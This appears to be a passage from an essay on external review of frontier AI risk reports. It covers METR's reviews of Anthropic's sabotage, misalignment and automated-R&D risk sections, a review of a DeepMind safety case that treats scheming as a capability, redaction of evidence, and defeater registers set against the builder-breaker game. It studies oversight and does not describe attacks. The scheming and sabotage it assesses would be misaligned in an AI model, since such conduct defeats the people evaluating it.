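The DeepMind review had a single round. The reviewers clarified the main claim with DeepMind beforehand and let it comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise worked from published documents. METR has had more access to Anthropic and has reviewed its risk reports repeatedly. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts and other private material.

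In spring 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk of catastrophe from AI systems that automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) identifies a possibility the argument had missed, that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. Counting the doubts already in the report wouldn't have revealed this possibility. METR published one review of the report as it stood in April and another that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. An appendix explains the differences, so readers can follow both the objection and the repair.

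Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has numbered claims and subclaims that a critic can attack one at a time. Claim 7 in its section on misalignment is "Threat modeling is sufficient", which in effect means that the list of dangers is complete enough. Stating this explicitly is useful because an incomplete list is the main weakness of any register of doubts. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

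METR had much more material for its review of the section on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR also found that the public report had understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. Anthropic told the public that research was significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator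 implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

The public wording accurately described the central estimate, and Anthropic had a reason to favor a lower figure, but the wording omitted the most important uncertainty. A critic who had only the public report could have doubted the claim but couldn't have shown what was wrong with it.

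| | Review of DeepMind's case | METR's autumn 2026 work at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | About 4 person-months | About 6 person-months |
| Main material | Published papers | Private report, internal data and about 15 interviews |
| What outsiders can check | Each defeater and the claim it attacks | The main conclusions, but not most of the key evidence |

The effort in the last column comes from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which reports the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. That effort includes a wider study of Anthropic's pace of progress. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR published a table of the important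 evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where they have to trust METR, though they can't check its judgement.

### A register and an informal game

Informal builder-breaker exchanges leave objections scattered across posts, comments and people's memories. Rohin Shah had to recall a 2016 objection to iterated amplification from memory. A register would have recorded which claim the objection disputed, how Christiano had answered it, and whether anyone still considered it unresolved. It could also list the evidence that would justify returning to a rejected scheme, which would help if builder-breaker players forget, as Demski suspected.

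The DeepMind review began with an informal reading, which gives some idea of how much the formal structure adds. Many of the later findings were already in the reviewers' first notes once the team combined them, and the more experienced reviewers had noticed more. The structure seems to have helped mainly by making these doubts precise and attaching them to claims. At the end, the team went back to the first notes and found several significant points that the structured work had never developed. For example, DeepMind treated scheming as something a model either can or can't do, although a model might be able to do it partially. Without the written notes, the team might have lost these points. No second team spent four months working informally for comparison, so we can't say how many of the findings needed the structure.

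People using a register still have to think of new failures themselves, and a register can't provide evidence about systems that don't exist. In the coding-assistant example, the developer could answer two of the doubts by running more tests. For most schemes in the ELK report, the bottom of the tree would contain no evidence even if a breaker labeled the gap precisely, because nobody had trained a predictor powerful enough to test them.

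A register also takes time, and the builder-breaker game is meant to be quick. Barrett and colleagues spent much of their four person-months reconstructing material that DeepMind hadn't published. They wrote that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early, because of problems they found almost at once, and asked for the missing material before going further. Christiano's breaker already works in roughly this order, leaving the details until last.
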